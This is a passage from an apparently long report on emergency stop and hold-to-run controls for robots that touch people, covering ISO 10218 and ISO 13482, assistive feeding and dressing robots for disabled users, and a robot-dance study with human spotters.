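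However, not everyone near the robot can have an enabling device. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*, a robot can have one on the pendant, one external device, or both, but not several external ones, so if three people are working close to the arm, at least one has no enabling device.

### Steering the robot by hand

In hand-guided control, the worker touching the robot also steers it. Universal Robots' page *3PE ボタン付きフリードライブ* describes a simple version for positioning the arm by hand. The worker lightly presses the enabling button, releases it, then lightly presses it again and holds it while pulling the arm into position. Letting go of the button ends the movement.

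This arrangement is close to the ideal in which the person in contact can always halt the machine, but how well it works depends on the switch. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that the worker will grip the handle harder if the arm suddenly pulls away. A harder grip would keep the robot moving if the handle had a two-position hold-to-run control, whereas a three-position switch would stop it, provided the squeeze was strong enough to push the switch into its third position. Tran and colleagues recorded grip as a sensor voltage, not as a force on a switch, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would be strong enough. An integrator could find out by testing the actual handle with people who have small or weak hands.

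### Who can start the robot again

A worker inside the robot's working area also needs to know that nobody else can start the robot. Part 2 has clauses on local control, from a station at the robot, and on remote control from elsewhere. With a single point of control, only one station at a time can command movement, so if a programmer has selected local control at the pendant, a colleague who presses "start" in an office should not be able to move the robot.

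This restriction applies to starting the robot, not to stopping it. An annex to the European edition of ISO (2025) matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the Machinery Directive. It lists single point of control and the restart interlock under "starting", and the emergency stop separately. This is consistent with the European Commission's guidance, under which the stop still works at a control position that has been locked out.

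Remote control adds the risk that the connection fails. For wireless controls, Part 1 draws on IEC 62745, the standard described earlier.

A restart interlock prevents a robot from moving after a stop until someone takes a deliberate action. The same ISO annex lists the interlock among the measures addressing the Directive's requirement on power failures, so a robot should not start moving just because the power comes back on.

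Engineers normally put the reset button outside the danger area but in clear view of the area, so that whoever resets the robot can see who is inside. This is harder to arrange at a shared bench, because the worker may be within the robot's reach all day. If that worker presses the emergency stop and a supervisor comes to reset it, the supervisor should ask the worker first, though no interlock can check that they have.

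### A worker and an arm at the same bench

Suppose a worker fits covers onto pumps while a force-limited arm hands over the parts. The program moves the arm slightly too far, pinning the worker's right hand against a metal fixture. Force limiting keeps the pressure below the limits described earlier, and the arm stops. The worker wants to make sure it stays stopped.

An enabling device doesn't help here, because the enabling buttons on Universal Robots' pendant work only in manual mode. When the robot is running its program automatically, even a worker holding the pendant can't stop the arm by squeezing a button hard. The emergency stop would work, but only if the worker can reach it with the left hand.

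Part 2 of ISO 10218 requires the application to have an emergency stop. The openly published text contains no general rule that a person in contact with the robot must be able to reach that stop. If the only button is on a pendant at the far end of the bench, the application has an emergency stop, but a trapped worker may be unable to use it.

The worker in this example needs a latched emergency stop to keep the arm from moving again after an automatic stop, because some protective stops can end by themselves. The low force of the contact is a good reason not to treat the button as protection from impact, as is the fact that a press would come too late to reduce that force.

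The European Commission's guide is clearer than the freely available parts of ISO 10218 because it ties the placement of emergency stops to workstations and to places where people could get trapped. This bench is both, so leaving it without a button the worker can reach would be hard to justify.

The worker should therefore have a stop within reach, but this follows from the risk assessment, and the openly published text does not explicitly make it a right. A practical way to check a bench is to switch the robot off and have the worker place a hand at each point where the arm could pin it. If the worker cannot press a stop from every position with the other hand, a foot or a knee, the integrator should move the button or add another. Pressing the stop may not free the hand, because someone may have to push the arm away without drive power, which Part 2 covers in a separate clause.

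Different workers would need the stop button in different positions. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, ten disabled workers took objects from an industrial arm at five distances. All ten had to lean forward to reach the farthest position, and six did for the next farthest. Five flinched when the robot moved to the nearest distance, although none showed signs of fear. An integrator who tests the button with one tall colleague could easily put it too far away for the person who will work there.

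### Where the standard stops applying

ISO wrote the series for workplaces where the people present are working adults and the public has no access or only restricted access. This includes laboratories and warehouses as well as factories. The definition does not require those adults to be able-bodied, so it can cover workers like those in the sheltered workshops. But ISO excludes several uses in which a robot touches people who are not operating it as part of their job:

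- medical uses and healthcare
- prosthetics and other aids for people with physical impairments
- service robots in places open to the public
- consumer products
- lifting or transporting people

ISO 10218 covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards that come from the platform's movement. Ding and colleagues point out that the standard also assumes a "fail-passive" robot, which is safe once it has stopped. That assumption is reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench, but a robot on two legs may fall over when it loses power.

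Whether ISO 10218 covers a robot arm depends on how the arm is used. The standard applies to a UR10e that hands parts to an assembly worker, but not to the same arm when a clinic fits it with a massage tool and uses it on patients, even though the robot then touches someone all the time.

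## What ISO 13482 gives the user of a care or service robot

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside factories and hospitals. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers "personal care robots", which improve people's quality of life and are not medical devices. A massage arm in a spa could be a personal care robot, but the same arm in a clinic would be a medical device if its purpose was to treat patients.

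### Operators, users and people who can let go

The edition concentrates on three types of robot:

- A mobile servant robot travels around and serves people, for example by fetching a drink. It may touch the user only while handing something over.
- A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens the user's own movements. The user wears some of these robots, such as exoskeletons, and simply holds others, such as powered walking aids.
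- A person carrier robot transports people, so its rider is in contact with it for the whole journey.

ISO defines an "operator" as the person designated to change the robot's settings and to start, monitor and stop it. A "user" is either the operator or the person who benefits from the robot's service. Someone a robot helps out of a chair is therefore a user, but is an operator only if designated as one. In a care home, the operator could be a staff member. The definitions allow the person in contact with the robot to have a stop control, but don't guarantee it.

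The openly published text comes closest to a guarantee in a note on physical assistant robots that are not fastened to the body. According to ISO, people can freely hold and release such a robot to control or stop its assistance. This works like a hold-to-run control and needs no separate button, but the user must be able to let go safely. Someone leaning on a powered walking aid may need the handles to stay upright. If the robot pulls away suddenly, the user will probably grip harder, as people did in Tran and colleagues' exoskeleton experiment.

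### "Irrespective of age or capability"

ISO 10218 assumes that users are working adults, but ISO says that ISO 13482 covers users "irrespective of age or capability". Designers must consider users' knowledge of the robot, their experience and their physical condition, as well as normal robot movements that users do not expect.

ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so its scope is narrower than it sounds. ISO's guidance report on the standard, ISO/TR 23482-2 (2019), classes an exoskeleton for healthy people as a personal care robot, but classes one that compensates for a disability, or a robot that transfers patients between bed and wheelchair, as a medical robot. The category depends on the intended use, so a manufacturer could sell one stand-up aid for tired legs under ISO 13482 and an identical one for people with muscular disease under medical rules. As a result, many of the people who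 would have the most trouble pressing a stop button use robots that ISO 13482 does not cover.

The 2014 edition also gives little guidance on how much force a frail person can take. It states that no complete, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time, and says future editions may add better data for children, elderly people and pregnant women. None of the technical annexes in ISO's 2024 draft of the next edition is devoted to such data, although the clause on collisions may include some figures. The draft still tells designers to check whether the approach speeds in ISO 13855 suit elderly people and children.

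### What the 2014 edition requires of a stop

ISO 13482 covers stopping in clause 6.2, which takes up about three pages of a document that costs 204 Swiss francs. A designer has to buy it to find out whether every care robot needs an emergency stop, where the device must be and when the manufacturer may leave it out, because the free text doesn't include these details.

ISO 13482 lists ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, among the documents designers need to apply it. ISO 13850's rules on latching, overriding other functions and not creating new hazards should therefore apply to a care robot's emergency stop too. But ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, so it takes precedence wherever its own emergency-stop clause, which is only in the paid text, differs. In Europe, the Machinery Directive's rules on emergency stops also apply.

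According to ISO's guidance report, a care robot can reach a safe state by slowing down or steering around people, as well as by making a protective stop. This is sensible for a kitchen robot, which would be useless if it halted each time somebody came near. But it also means a user can't count on the robot to stop whenever its sensors detect them.

The guidance report recommends keeping forces low enough to avoid pain "or discomfort" when contact is part of the task. This recommendation is stricter than the industrial force limits, which mark the onset of pain or slight injury. It is also harder to automate, because only the user knows whether a strap is uncomfortable.

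Under the guidance report, manufacturers should also plan how the robot will make and release contact. If a robot freezes while gripping someone's forearm, the person can't get away, so a robot that holds people needs a way to release them as well as a stop control.

### A robot that helps someone stand up

ISO's guidance report works through risk assessments for five robots, including a physical assistant that is not fastened to the user. The same method can show what a stop button should and should not do on a robot that helps someone stand up. The robot below and the way its hazards are divided are both invented.

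Suppose the robot has a wheeled base and two padded arms with handles. The user sits in an armchair, takes both handles and holds down a button under the right thumb. The arms then rise over about five seconds and take part of the user's weight. Letting go of the button stops the movement. The robot also has a red emergency stop between the handles. The user is 80, lives alone and walks well once standing, so the manufacturer sells the robot as a personal care robot.

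ISO's method has three steps in a fixed order. The designer first removes hazards through the design itself, for example by using a motor too weak to hurt anyone. The designer then adds safeguards and complementary measures, including the emergency stop, only for the risks that remain, and provides warnings and instructions last.

| What could go wrong | Main protection | What the user's stop adds |
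|---|---|---|
| The arms rise too fast and wrench a shoulder | Low-speed gearing and automatic speed monitoring | Very little, because the injury comes first |
| The base rolls away while the user leans on it | Brakes that must lock before the arms can move | Nothing, and pressing it must not release the brakes |
| An arm traps a thigh against the chair | Wide gaps, rounded edges and a force limit | It keeps the arm from moving again |
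| The arms start before the user is ready | Sensors that check for a hand on each handle | A back-up if a sensor fails |
| A normal lift hurts a sore shoulder | The user's stop | It is the only protection during the lift |
| The user feels dizzy halfway up | The user's stop, and arms that still support the user | It prevents the robot from lifting further |

The user would usually stop this robot by releasing the thumb button, with the red button as a backup. The red button switches the motors off, so the arms need brakes or self-locking gears that can hold the user's weight without power. A dizzy user would also need a way to sit down again, so a "lower me" button might get more use than the red one.

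### How a user's frailty affects the electronics

The hazard in which the arms rise too fast also shows how reliable the automatic protection has to be. To find the performance level (PL) that a safety function needs, designers can use a decision tree in ISO 13849-1 with three questions. For speed monitoring on the stand-up robot, the answers might be:

1. How severe is the injury? A torn shoulder or a fall can cause lasting harm, so the designer chooses "serious".
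2. How long or how often is someone exposed? The robot operates only while it is holding a person, so the designer would probably choose "frequent or long".
3. Can the person avoid the harm? If so, the function needs PL d. If avoidance is scarcely possible, it needs PL e.

The third answer matters because PL e allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures as PL d. A similar scheme for estimating risk in ISO's guidance report counts avoidance as possible when a person "can notice and has time to evade". A fit 30-year-old might let go and drop back into the chair, but the 80-year-old probably could not. The robot therefore needs more reliable electronics for the older user, even though its movements are the same.

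A stop button does not justify the lower level for a sudden movement, because the user cannot press it in time to avoid the harm. A designer could more reasonably argue for the lower level for a slow fault, such as arms that creep upwards by a centimetre a second, if the particular user can feel the movement and press the button.

The 2014 edition recommends performance levels for high-risk and low-risk versions of each typical type of robot. According to the guidance report, a manufacturer's own risk assessment can lead to a higher or lower level, but a lower one needs substantial, documented reasons. The 2024 draft puts the requirements for safety functions in a compulsory annex of about 17 pages. The annex still has headings for judging severity, probability and the possibility of avoidance, so the manufacturer's judgement will probably continue to matter.

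### The revision for service robots

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with one called *Safety requirements for service robots*. National members voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at that stage, with the 2014 edition in force. The European version was scheduled for publication on 22 March 2026 but was still unpublished in April. Final votes on ISO standards normally last eight weeks, so the new edition could replace the old one at fairly short notice.

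The 2024 draft extends the scope to robots for professional services and adds clauses on cyber security and on robots that use lifts. It also has a separate chapter on wearable robots, which includes the hazards of losing power. It defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one "that a user can overpower". A user who can overpower the robot can stop it without a button or battery, but this depends on the user's strength. An exoskeleton that a nurse can overpower may be too strong for an older person.

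People whom robots carry would lose coverage under the draft, because ISO removed the clauses on person carriers and left no requirements for transporting people. ISO 10218 also excludes robots that lift or transport people, and so does an ISO working draft on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still at an early stage in April 2026. If ISO keeps these scopes, a non-medical robot that carries someone from an armchair to the dinner table will fall outside all three documents, though general machinery law would still apply to it in Europe. The stand-up robot is a borderline case, because the user's feet stay on the floor.

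Several clauses of the draft matter to anyone a robot is touching. ISO publishes their headings but sells the text, which may have changed in the final draft.

| Clause | Heading | What the person in contact needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 4.12 | Autonomous decisions and actions | What the robot may do without asking |
| 6.2 | Robot stopping, including braking | How it stops, and how far it moves first |
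| 6.3 | Start and restart interlocking | What has to happen before it moves again |
| 6.10 | Moving robot in emergency situations | How to get a stopped robot off someone |
| 6.12.5 | Multiple command devices | Whose command counts |
| 6.12.6 | Cableless or detachable command device | Whether a handset's stop button is working |
| 6.12.7 | Protection against unauthorized use | Who may use the controls |

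The 2014 edition has no clause with a heading like that of 6.10. The guidance report's first example shows why such a clause is useful: a robot that fetches and carries things for elderly people at home, weighs 150 kilograms and travels at up to one metre a second. Suppose it pins its owner against a kitchen counter and stops with its wheels locked. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, sliding it away would take a push of about 0.5 × 150 × 9.81 = 736 newtons, equal to the weight of 75 kilograms. Few elderly people could push that hard, so the robot would need a brake release that the trapped person or a visitor could find and use.

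In 2019 ISO expected robots to become more autonomous and thought future revisions would probably expand the clause on autonomous decisions. The clause still takes up about a page in the 2024 draft, as it did in the 2014 edition.

ISO's guidance on responsibility assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and that users are not responsible for harm from its decisions if they use it as intended. By that reasoning, a manufacturer could not excuse a robot's bad decision by pointing out that the user failed to press the stop button. But the guidance is not law, and a court might disagree.

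### When several people have a control

A care robot could have three command devices: a button for the user, a handset for a visiting carer and a phone app for a daughter who lives elsewhere. The rule that a stop takes priority over a start also applies here, so if the user presses stop and the daughter then taps "continue", the robot should stay where it is.

Suppose the robot has lifted the user halfway to standing when the user presses stop because a shoulder hurts. The carer can see that the user is unsteady and wants the robot to finish the lift. If a stop always takes priority, the user stays in an awkward position, and the carer may well be right that standing would be safer. But a carer who can override the user's stop can also override it when the user is right about the pain, which the carer cannot feel. It is better to give the stop priority and let either of them command a slow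 descent afterwards.

Wireless handsets need particular care. ISO's draft does not list IEC 62745, the standard on wireless controls, among its normative references, but it does list IEC 60204-1, which has its own rules for cableless control. The red button on a detachable handset looks the same whether or not the handset is connected, so a frightened user may reach for one that does not work.

The draft also has a heading for a single command device that controls several robots. If one handset in a care home could select any of four robots, a press meant for the robot in room 2 could stop the one in room 3. A stop button fixed to each robot avoids this mistake.

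### Open access and misuse

If anyone can reach a robot's stop button, a child can press it for fun, a confused resident can press it repeatedly and a stranger can press it to steal a parcel from a delivery robot. The draft has clauses on unauthorised use, unintended operation and access privileges, and a manufacturer might respond to them with a PIN code or a child lock.

A lock on starting the robot and changing its settings is reasonable. The 150-kilogram robot in ISO's example accepts spoken commands and also begins a task when somebody puts an object on its tray or takes one off, so a visiting toddler could set it moving. A lock on the stop button is much harder to defend, because the person who most needs to press it may be a visitor who has never seen the robot. It helps if that visitor can recognise the button, and BSI, the British standards body, advises manufacturers who follow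 ISO 13482 to mark all switches and controls clearly.

Stray presses are often harmless, as when a child stops a robot that is fetching tea. They matter far more when the stand-up robot is holding someone halfway out of a chair. But if a stray press would make the robot drop its user, so would a genuine one, and a lock would not fix that fault. The manufacturer has to make the stop safe at every point of the lift, as ISO 13850 requires. A stray press then wastes some of the user's time and effort, and the manufacturer can make one less likely by placing the button so that it faces the user and is harder for others to reach.

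Confused users are different, because what they do is often not misuse. A person with dementia who presses stop because a machine is touching them is using the button for its purpose, even if they agreed to the lift a minute earlier. If they press it every time, the robot cannot help them stand, and a human carer will have to.

Staff who have to reset a robot after ten stops a day may tape over the stop button or move it out of reach. ISO warns that people may violate even well-designed safeguards, and gives this as a reason to rely on inherently safe design first.

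Restricting the reset to authorised people would discourage pranks, but could leave someone who lives alone stuck halfway out of an armchair until help arrives. The user of a home robot should therefore be able to reset the stop from where the robot is holding them. This adds little risk, because a reset does not restart the robot, and the manufacturer can still limit who may start it.

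## When the person in contact cannot press a button

A stop button within reach is useless to someone who cannot move a hand. People with severe paralysis are among those who could gain most from a robot that feeds, washes or dresses them. Researchers have let them control robots with head movements, speech, breath and the electrical activity of paralysed muscles. These inputs can also stop a robot, but each fails in particular situations, some of which arise at every meal.

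### A robot driven by muscle signals

Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, tested using muscle signals to control a robot in a home. The robot was a Stretch, a light wheeled machine with one arm. The user was a 39-year-old man whose spinal cord injury, 19 years earlier, had left him unable to move his hands or feel anything below the injury. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to bend or turn a wrist, his muscles produced weak electrical activity even if the hand stayed still, and software used it to identify the movement he was attempting. Another man, aged 74, provided signals for testing the software but did not drive the robot.

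The trial lasted 12 days, five for adjusting the system and seven with a fixed set-up. The man completed 11 different tasks, which took 2 to 13 minutes each. Some required the robot to touch him, for example to wipe his face with a towel or scratch his shoulder.

The man had no stop button, but the robot has one on its head, which Yang and colleagues describe as a way for the researcher or a caregiver to step in. He could stop the robot by relaxing, because it moved only while he kept up a gesture, or by switching gesture control off with a voice command. If a joint met too much resistance, limits on the motor current halted it. A laser scanner slowed the wheels near obstacles, but he had no similar protection from the arm and had to watch it himself.

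After one steering error, the arm and wrist touched his torso. He was unhurt, and Yang and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how the current limits keep the risk low. The person in contact usually notices pressure first, but he probably could not feel the arm on his torso. Someone standing nearby with a clear view might have noticed the contact before he did.

The muscle signals themselves were fairly quick. The software takes a reading every 40 milliseconds and issues a command only if at least six of the last 11 readings agree, which takes 240 to 440 milliseconds. This voting and some averaging cut the rate of false gestures from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right.

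The same voting delays a stop. When the man relaxes, six new readings have to arrive before the old gesture loses its majority, which takes about 240 milliseconds. The software sends commands to the robot ten times a second, so passing on the change may take another tenth of a second. His reaction time and the robot's braking add to the delay.

### The PR2 in Henry Evans's home

An older home trial also left the physical stops to other people. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes lending a PR2, a two-armed robot about the size of a person, to Henry Evans for seven days in September 2016. A stroke had left Evans unable to speak, with a little movement in his head, left elbow and left thumb. He controlled the robot through a web page, using a head tracker to move the pointer and his thumb to click.

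Grice and Kemp trained Jane Evans, the user's wife and main caregiver, to use the robot's emergency stops. Two researchers also lived in the house and watched every session. Her husband used the robot for more than 22 hours and performed 59 tasks, including shaving and feeding himself yogurt, without an incident.

Through his web page, he drove the robot's base by holding down the mouse button, and the base stopped when he let go. Each click moved an arm one step of 1.5 to 25 centimetres, and letting go of the button did not stop a step he had already sent. Step length matters a great deal when a gripper is close to the face. Padding, touch-sensitive fabric and slow, yielding arms reduced the harm a wrong step could do.

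### Robots that feed, dress and wash people

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested a PR2 as a feeding robot with eight people with motor impairments, and an experimenter was always present with the stop button. Two more recent feeding projects gave a stop button to the person eating.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes the first project, a robot arm attached to a wheelchair or a hospital table. Six people with motor impairments each used it to eat a meal on a university campus. One of them, Jonathan Ko, then used it at home for ten meals over five days, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). The researchers placed an accessibility switch, a large button for people with limited movement,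 within each user's reach as an emergency stop. Users could also pause the robot in an app on their own phone or tablet.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) provided six meals at home for two people, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. The user and an experimenter each had a physical emergency stop throughout. The switch the paper cites is sold as a 100-gram model, so a push of about one newton should trigger it.

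Neither project's main results include how often anyone pressed the emergency stop, but both record what users thought of the robots. Both of Jenamani and colleagues' users said the robot gave them more control over their meals than their caregivers did. Five of Nanavati and colleagues' six users agreed that they had felt confident of staying safe, though a user can feel safe without ever having tested the stop.

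The records of what went wrong are more useful for judging the stops. In Jenamani and colleagues' study, an experimenter had to help 18 times, seven of them because a network fault blocked commands from the web page. In Nanavati and colleagues' study, full-screen pop-ups kept covering one man's app. Either fault could make an on-screen pause button unusable, so a separate switch is a sensible precaution. But switches have problems too. Nanavati and colleagues had to replace a worn adapter on theirs, and in Ko's home the switch, his mouth joystick and his laptop left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to "threading a needle".

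A user may also hesitate to press a stop that only someone else can undo. According to Nanavati and colleagues, two earlier wheelchair-mounted feeding systems let the user stop the robot but not restart it. Their own app allows both, so a user who coughs can pause the fork and then carry on eating. When face detection was unreliable and Ko did not want the fork "nearing my eyes", he steered it to his mouth himself.

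In research on robot-assisted dressing, people often stop the robot by speaking. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) describes 22 trials with each of 12 people aged 21 to 39. A trial ended if the participant asked to stop or if the force exceeded 18 newtons, far below the industrial limits for contact. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the word "pause" halts all movement, but if the user complains of pain, the software asks whether to continue more gently or abort. A person in pain should not have to answer a question before the robot stops.

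People need a way to stop a robot that is touching them, even if they find its touch comfortable. In tests of the bed-bathing robot in *RABBIT* (2024), everyone who had been neutral or uneasy about a robot touching them later reported feeling comfortable. This is good evidence that the washing was gentle, but little evidence of what a person could do if it became rough.

### How well each input works as a stop

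**Accessible switches** are probably the best choice for anyone who can press one. Nanavati and colleagues' software checks the switch 60 times a second, which adds very little delay. It also monitors whether the switch is connected. If the robot receives no "all clear" signal for half a second, it stops. The speed limit near the mouth was 12 centimetres a second for most of their users, so the fork could travel 6 centimetres in that time.

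**On-screen buttons** take longer, because the user first has to move a pointer to them. Grice and Kemp measured how fast 15 people with severe motor impairments could point with their own devices, which included trackballs, head trackers, an eye tracker, voice control and a stick held in the mouth. They expressed the results in bits per second, a measure that allows for the size and distance of the target:

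time = log₂(distance ÷ width + 1) ÷ pointing speed

A stop button seven times its own width away from the pointer has an index of difficulty of 3 bits. The average participant, at 2.36 bits a second, would need about 1.3 seconds to reach it. The fastest would need 0.7 seconds and the slowest 4.2. A fork moving at 12 centimetres a second would travel 15 centimetres before the average user reached the button, and half a metre before the slowest did. An app could avoid most of this delay by letting the user rest the pointer on the stop button before the robot moves.

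To stop the robot by gaze, the user also has to look away from it and at the screen. Only one of Grice and Kemp's 15 participants used an eye tracker, which is too few to compare gaze with other inputs.

**Voice and breath** are often unavailable during a meal. One of Nanavati and colleagues' users controlled his phone by voice and could not give commands while other people were talking or while he was chewing, which took around 30 seconds a bite. Ko clicked by sucking on a mouth joystick, which can cause choking when there is food in the mouth. So neither man could safely use his normal input just after the fork had been in his mouth. Henry Evans could not have relied on his voice at any time. Even for people who can speak, strength of voice varies from day to day, as Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues learned from a user they worked with for a long time (*Multiple Ways of Working with Users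 to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, 2024).

A robot can reduce the need for a stop by waiting until the user is ready. The system in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and pauses feeding until the chewing subsides. All 15 people who tried it while eating alone found the timing appropriate, compared with eight for a robot that fed them at fixed intervals. But the sensors cannot detect when someone with an empty mouth doesn't want any more food.

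**Head and face gestures** are easily confused with ordinary movements. One user in Jenamani and colleagues' study leaned forward to drink, and the software registered this as the nod that meant "finished" and moved the cup away too early. The user switched to a button. Another user had to signal by holding their mouth open for a long time, because conversation would have triggered the normal open-mouth signal.

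Jenamani and colleagues tested gesture detectors with three people without disabilities, who imitated the movements of disabled users. Detectors adapted to each person scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0.63 for standard ones. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a score of 0.90 means the software misses one gesture in ten. That may be acceptable for requesting the next bite, but not for an emergency stop. Requiring a longer gesture would reduce false alarms but delay the stop. One gesture in this test, holding the mouth open for five seconds, is far too slow for an emergency.

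**Muscle signals** worked better in Yang and colleagues' trial because the user stopped the robot by relaxing. If the software fails to detect a gesture, the robot merely halts when it should have moved. The dangerous error is detecting a gesture while the muscles are at rest, and the voting made that error rare. But the error rates depend on a good fit. When a sleeve slipped or its contact with the skin changed, the researchers had to retrain the software, typically twice a day. After a night without sleep, the man also seemed to miss several cues to make a gesture.

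**Pushing the robot away** needs no separate device. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if it meets one newton of force, the weight of a small apple, while moving the fork toward the face. Jenamani and colleagues' robot yields to a light push while placing food inside the mouth, and under excessive force the fork breaks off, leaving only its tip in the mouth. A low threshold also causes false stops. When Nanavati and colleagues' robot was left with its fork touching the table, the force reading blocked every later movement until the researchers added a fix.

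Refusing is even simpler if the robot stops in front of the mouth and the user leans forward to take the food, because someone who doesn't want the bite can just not lean. But people who cannot lean need the robot to put the food inside their mouth, and Jenamani and colleagues' robot follows the head while doing so. Turning away may therefore not end the contact until the head leaves the zone the researchers have set, so the people who can move least again have the weakest way of refusing.

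### Pressing to stop or holding to run

Most of these inputs can work either as press-to-stop, like an ordinary stop button, or as hold-to-run. The table compares the two in five situations.

| Situation | Press-to-stop | Hold-to-run |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle spasm | May trigger a stop by accident, or keep the hand away from the button | May keep the signal going, so the robot does not stop |
| Fainting | The robot carries on | The robot stops, unless a limp hand or head still rests on the control |
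| Fatigue | Takes no effort until needed, but the user may then be too weak to press | The robot stops whenever the user tires |
| Lost signal | The stop no longer works, unless the robot monitors the connection | The robot stops |
| Mouth full or covered | A voice or breath stop may not work | The robot stops if the control needs voice or breath, perhaps with the fork still in the mouth |

Hold-to-run works better if the user faints or the signal fails, so it is attractive for short, risky movements such as bringing a fork to the face. It is a poor choice for someone whose muscles tire quickly, as they often do in multiple sclerosis, and it can be dangerous for someone whose spasms clamp the hand shut. A three-position enabling device would stop the robot if a spasm squeezed the switch hard enough, but many people with paralysis cannot hold a switch in its middle position.

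Muscle-signal software might be able to imitate such a switch. Yang and colleagues trained their software on efforts of 15 to 40% of the user's maximum, so it could in principle treat a much stronger contraction as a stop command. Designers would have to test this with people who have spasms, because the software could still classify a weak spasm as an ordinary gesture.

Press-to-stop suits long tasks with little movement. In his most successful use of the PR2, Henry Evans had it hold out a hairbrush and a towel for about two and a half hours so that he could scratch his head and wipe his mouth. Holding a button down for that long would have been exhausting, and pointless because the arms were hardly moving. He needed a way to move the arms away when he wanted to stop.

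People's preferences also differ. One of the disabled people Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said that hitting a switch and then waiting for something to happen made them feel "no longer in control". Others wanted the robot to do more by itself, especially when they ate with company. A robot could offer hold-to-run for movements towards the face and press-to-stop for everything else, but the user should be able to change this as an illness progresses or from day to day.

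### Should someone else also have a stop?

The disability-rights case for user control is that people should decide what happens to their own bodies, including when a machine touches them. In interviews that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues summarise, people with motor impairments wanted to control robotic aids at all times and to have time alone. If a rule required a second person to stand by with a button, the robot could not give them that time. Evans said that his hairbrush-and-towel arrangement "completely obviated the need for a human caregiver" once the robot was on.

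The best reply is that a right to stop the robot is of little use when the user's input does not work. Someone who is choking cannot speak and may be unable to press anything. Someone without feeling in the torso may not know that the robot needs to be stopped. The user may therefore want a second person to have a stop button, which can help in some of these cases.

The way researchers ran the trials also supports giving a second person a stop. Yang and colleagues kept a researcher near the robot, Grice and Kemp had two researchers in the house, and both feeding projects had researchers at every meal. The trials' good safety records therefore come from supervised use and cannot show that the user's own stop would have been enough. An occupational therapist who assessed Ko's meals found that the robot had raised his independence from "dependent" to "supervision", a level at which a caregiver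 is still on standby.

However, supervision has a drawback that safety records leave out. Ko said that if the researchers had not been there, he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour or so, without feeling guilty that somebody was waiting. The trials also don't show that the second person's button prevented any injuries, because they don't report how often anyone pressed it.

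The two sides disagree more about who has to be in the room than about buttons. A caregiver can have a stop button without weakening the user's, but requiring a caregiver to be present prevents the user from using the robot alone. It seems reasonable to have someone present while a new user finds out which inputs fail and when. After that, an adult who understands the risks should be able to choose to use the robot alone, provided that it stops when it loses the signal and is too weak to cause serious injury. People at high risk of choking are a harder case, but they may need someone with them at meals even without a robot, because the food itself is dangerous for them.

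## When someone else holds the stop

In one of the home feeding trials, the user and an experimenter each had a stop button. Many people whom a robot touches have no button, so someone else has to stop the robot for them. This proxy can act when the person is asleep, busy or unaware of the danger, but has to infer whether the person wants the contact.

### Two dancers, two arms and two button holders

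Benford and colleagues had members of their own team hold the stop. They ran five three-day workshops with four professional dancers and eight researchers. The project built on earlier work with disabled dancers, and at least one of the four dancers wore prostheses.

The team linked two Franka Emika robot arms. One dancer, the "Manipulator", held down buttons at the end of the first arm and moved it by hand. The second arm copied each movement while another dancer, the "Responder", danced in contact with it.

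Each dancer had a spotter with a red emergency stop button, but the dancers had none. Other team members ran the software, repositioned the robots and directed the dancing. Everyone agreed beforehand how to signal that they were ready and when to use the red buttons. The Manipulator could presumably halt both arms by holding still, but the Responder could only move away or rely on the spotter.

The arm the Manipulator guided also locked automatically when its speed, acceleration or torque exceeded the manufacturer's limits. This often cut a dance short when nobody was in danger. The dancers tried wiggling the arm to find the limit by feel, but they couldn't do so reliably and had to move more slowly. So they already knew how a needless stop could spoil an improvisation.

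On 6 February 2024, one spotter decided not to press the stop button, and in another case the stop came only just in time. In the first case, the Manipulator was dancing with closed eyes to concentrate on the feel of the arm. The Responder turned away from the second arm several times, then crouched underneath it. The Manipulator suddenly swung the arm down, and it lightly touched the Responder's back, and the Responder ducked. The spotter winced, with a hand hovering over the button, but did not press it.

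The Responder was delighted with the dance and compared the moment to having a human partner whose lead is clear. The spotter had been uncomfortable throughout and nearly pressed the button, but believed the Responder was taking the risks on purpose. The spotter remembered thinking, "Should I make the decision to shut it down?"

The Responder's reaction suggests that the spotter was right. But the spotter was also lucky, because the Manipulator could not see the Responder and might have swung the arm harder. Of the three people, only the spotter could both see what was happening and press the button.

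The second case is the near miss from the start of this report, in which an arm moved towards the legs of a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. Someone had played a recording from one arm on the other by mistake. The arms were the same model, but one had open floor around it and the other stood in a tighter space beside raised seating. A 40-second video shows how long people took to act:

- At 12 seconds, the spotter's eyes followed the end of the arm as it moved lower, and the person running the software looked up.
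- At 20 seconds, the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the spotter. The person running the software made a worried noise and stood up.
- At 27 seconds, the arm reached its highest point and quickly changed direction towards the dancer's legs.
- At 29 seconds, the spotter pressed the button.

The dancer looked worried nine seconds before the spotter pressed the stop, but nobody said anything. Slow reflexes were not the main problem, since the spotter pressed within about two seconds of the arm's change of direction. The cushions, which the team had added for safety, may also have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

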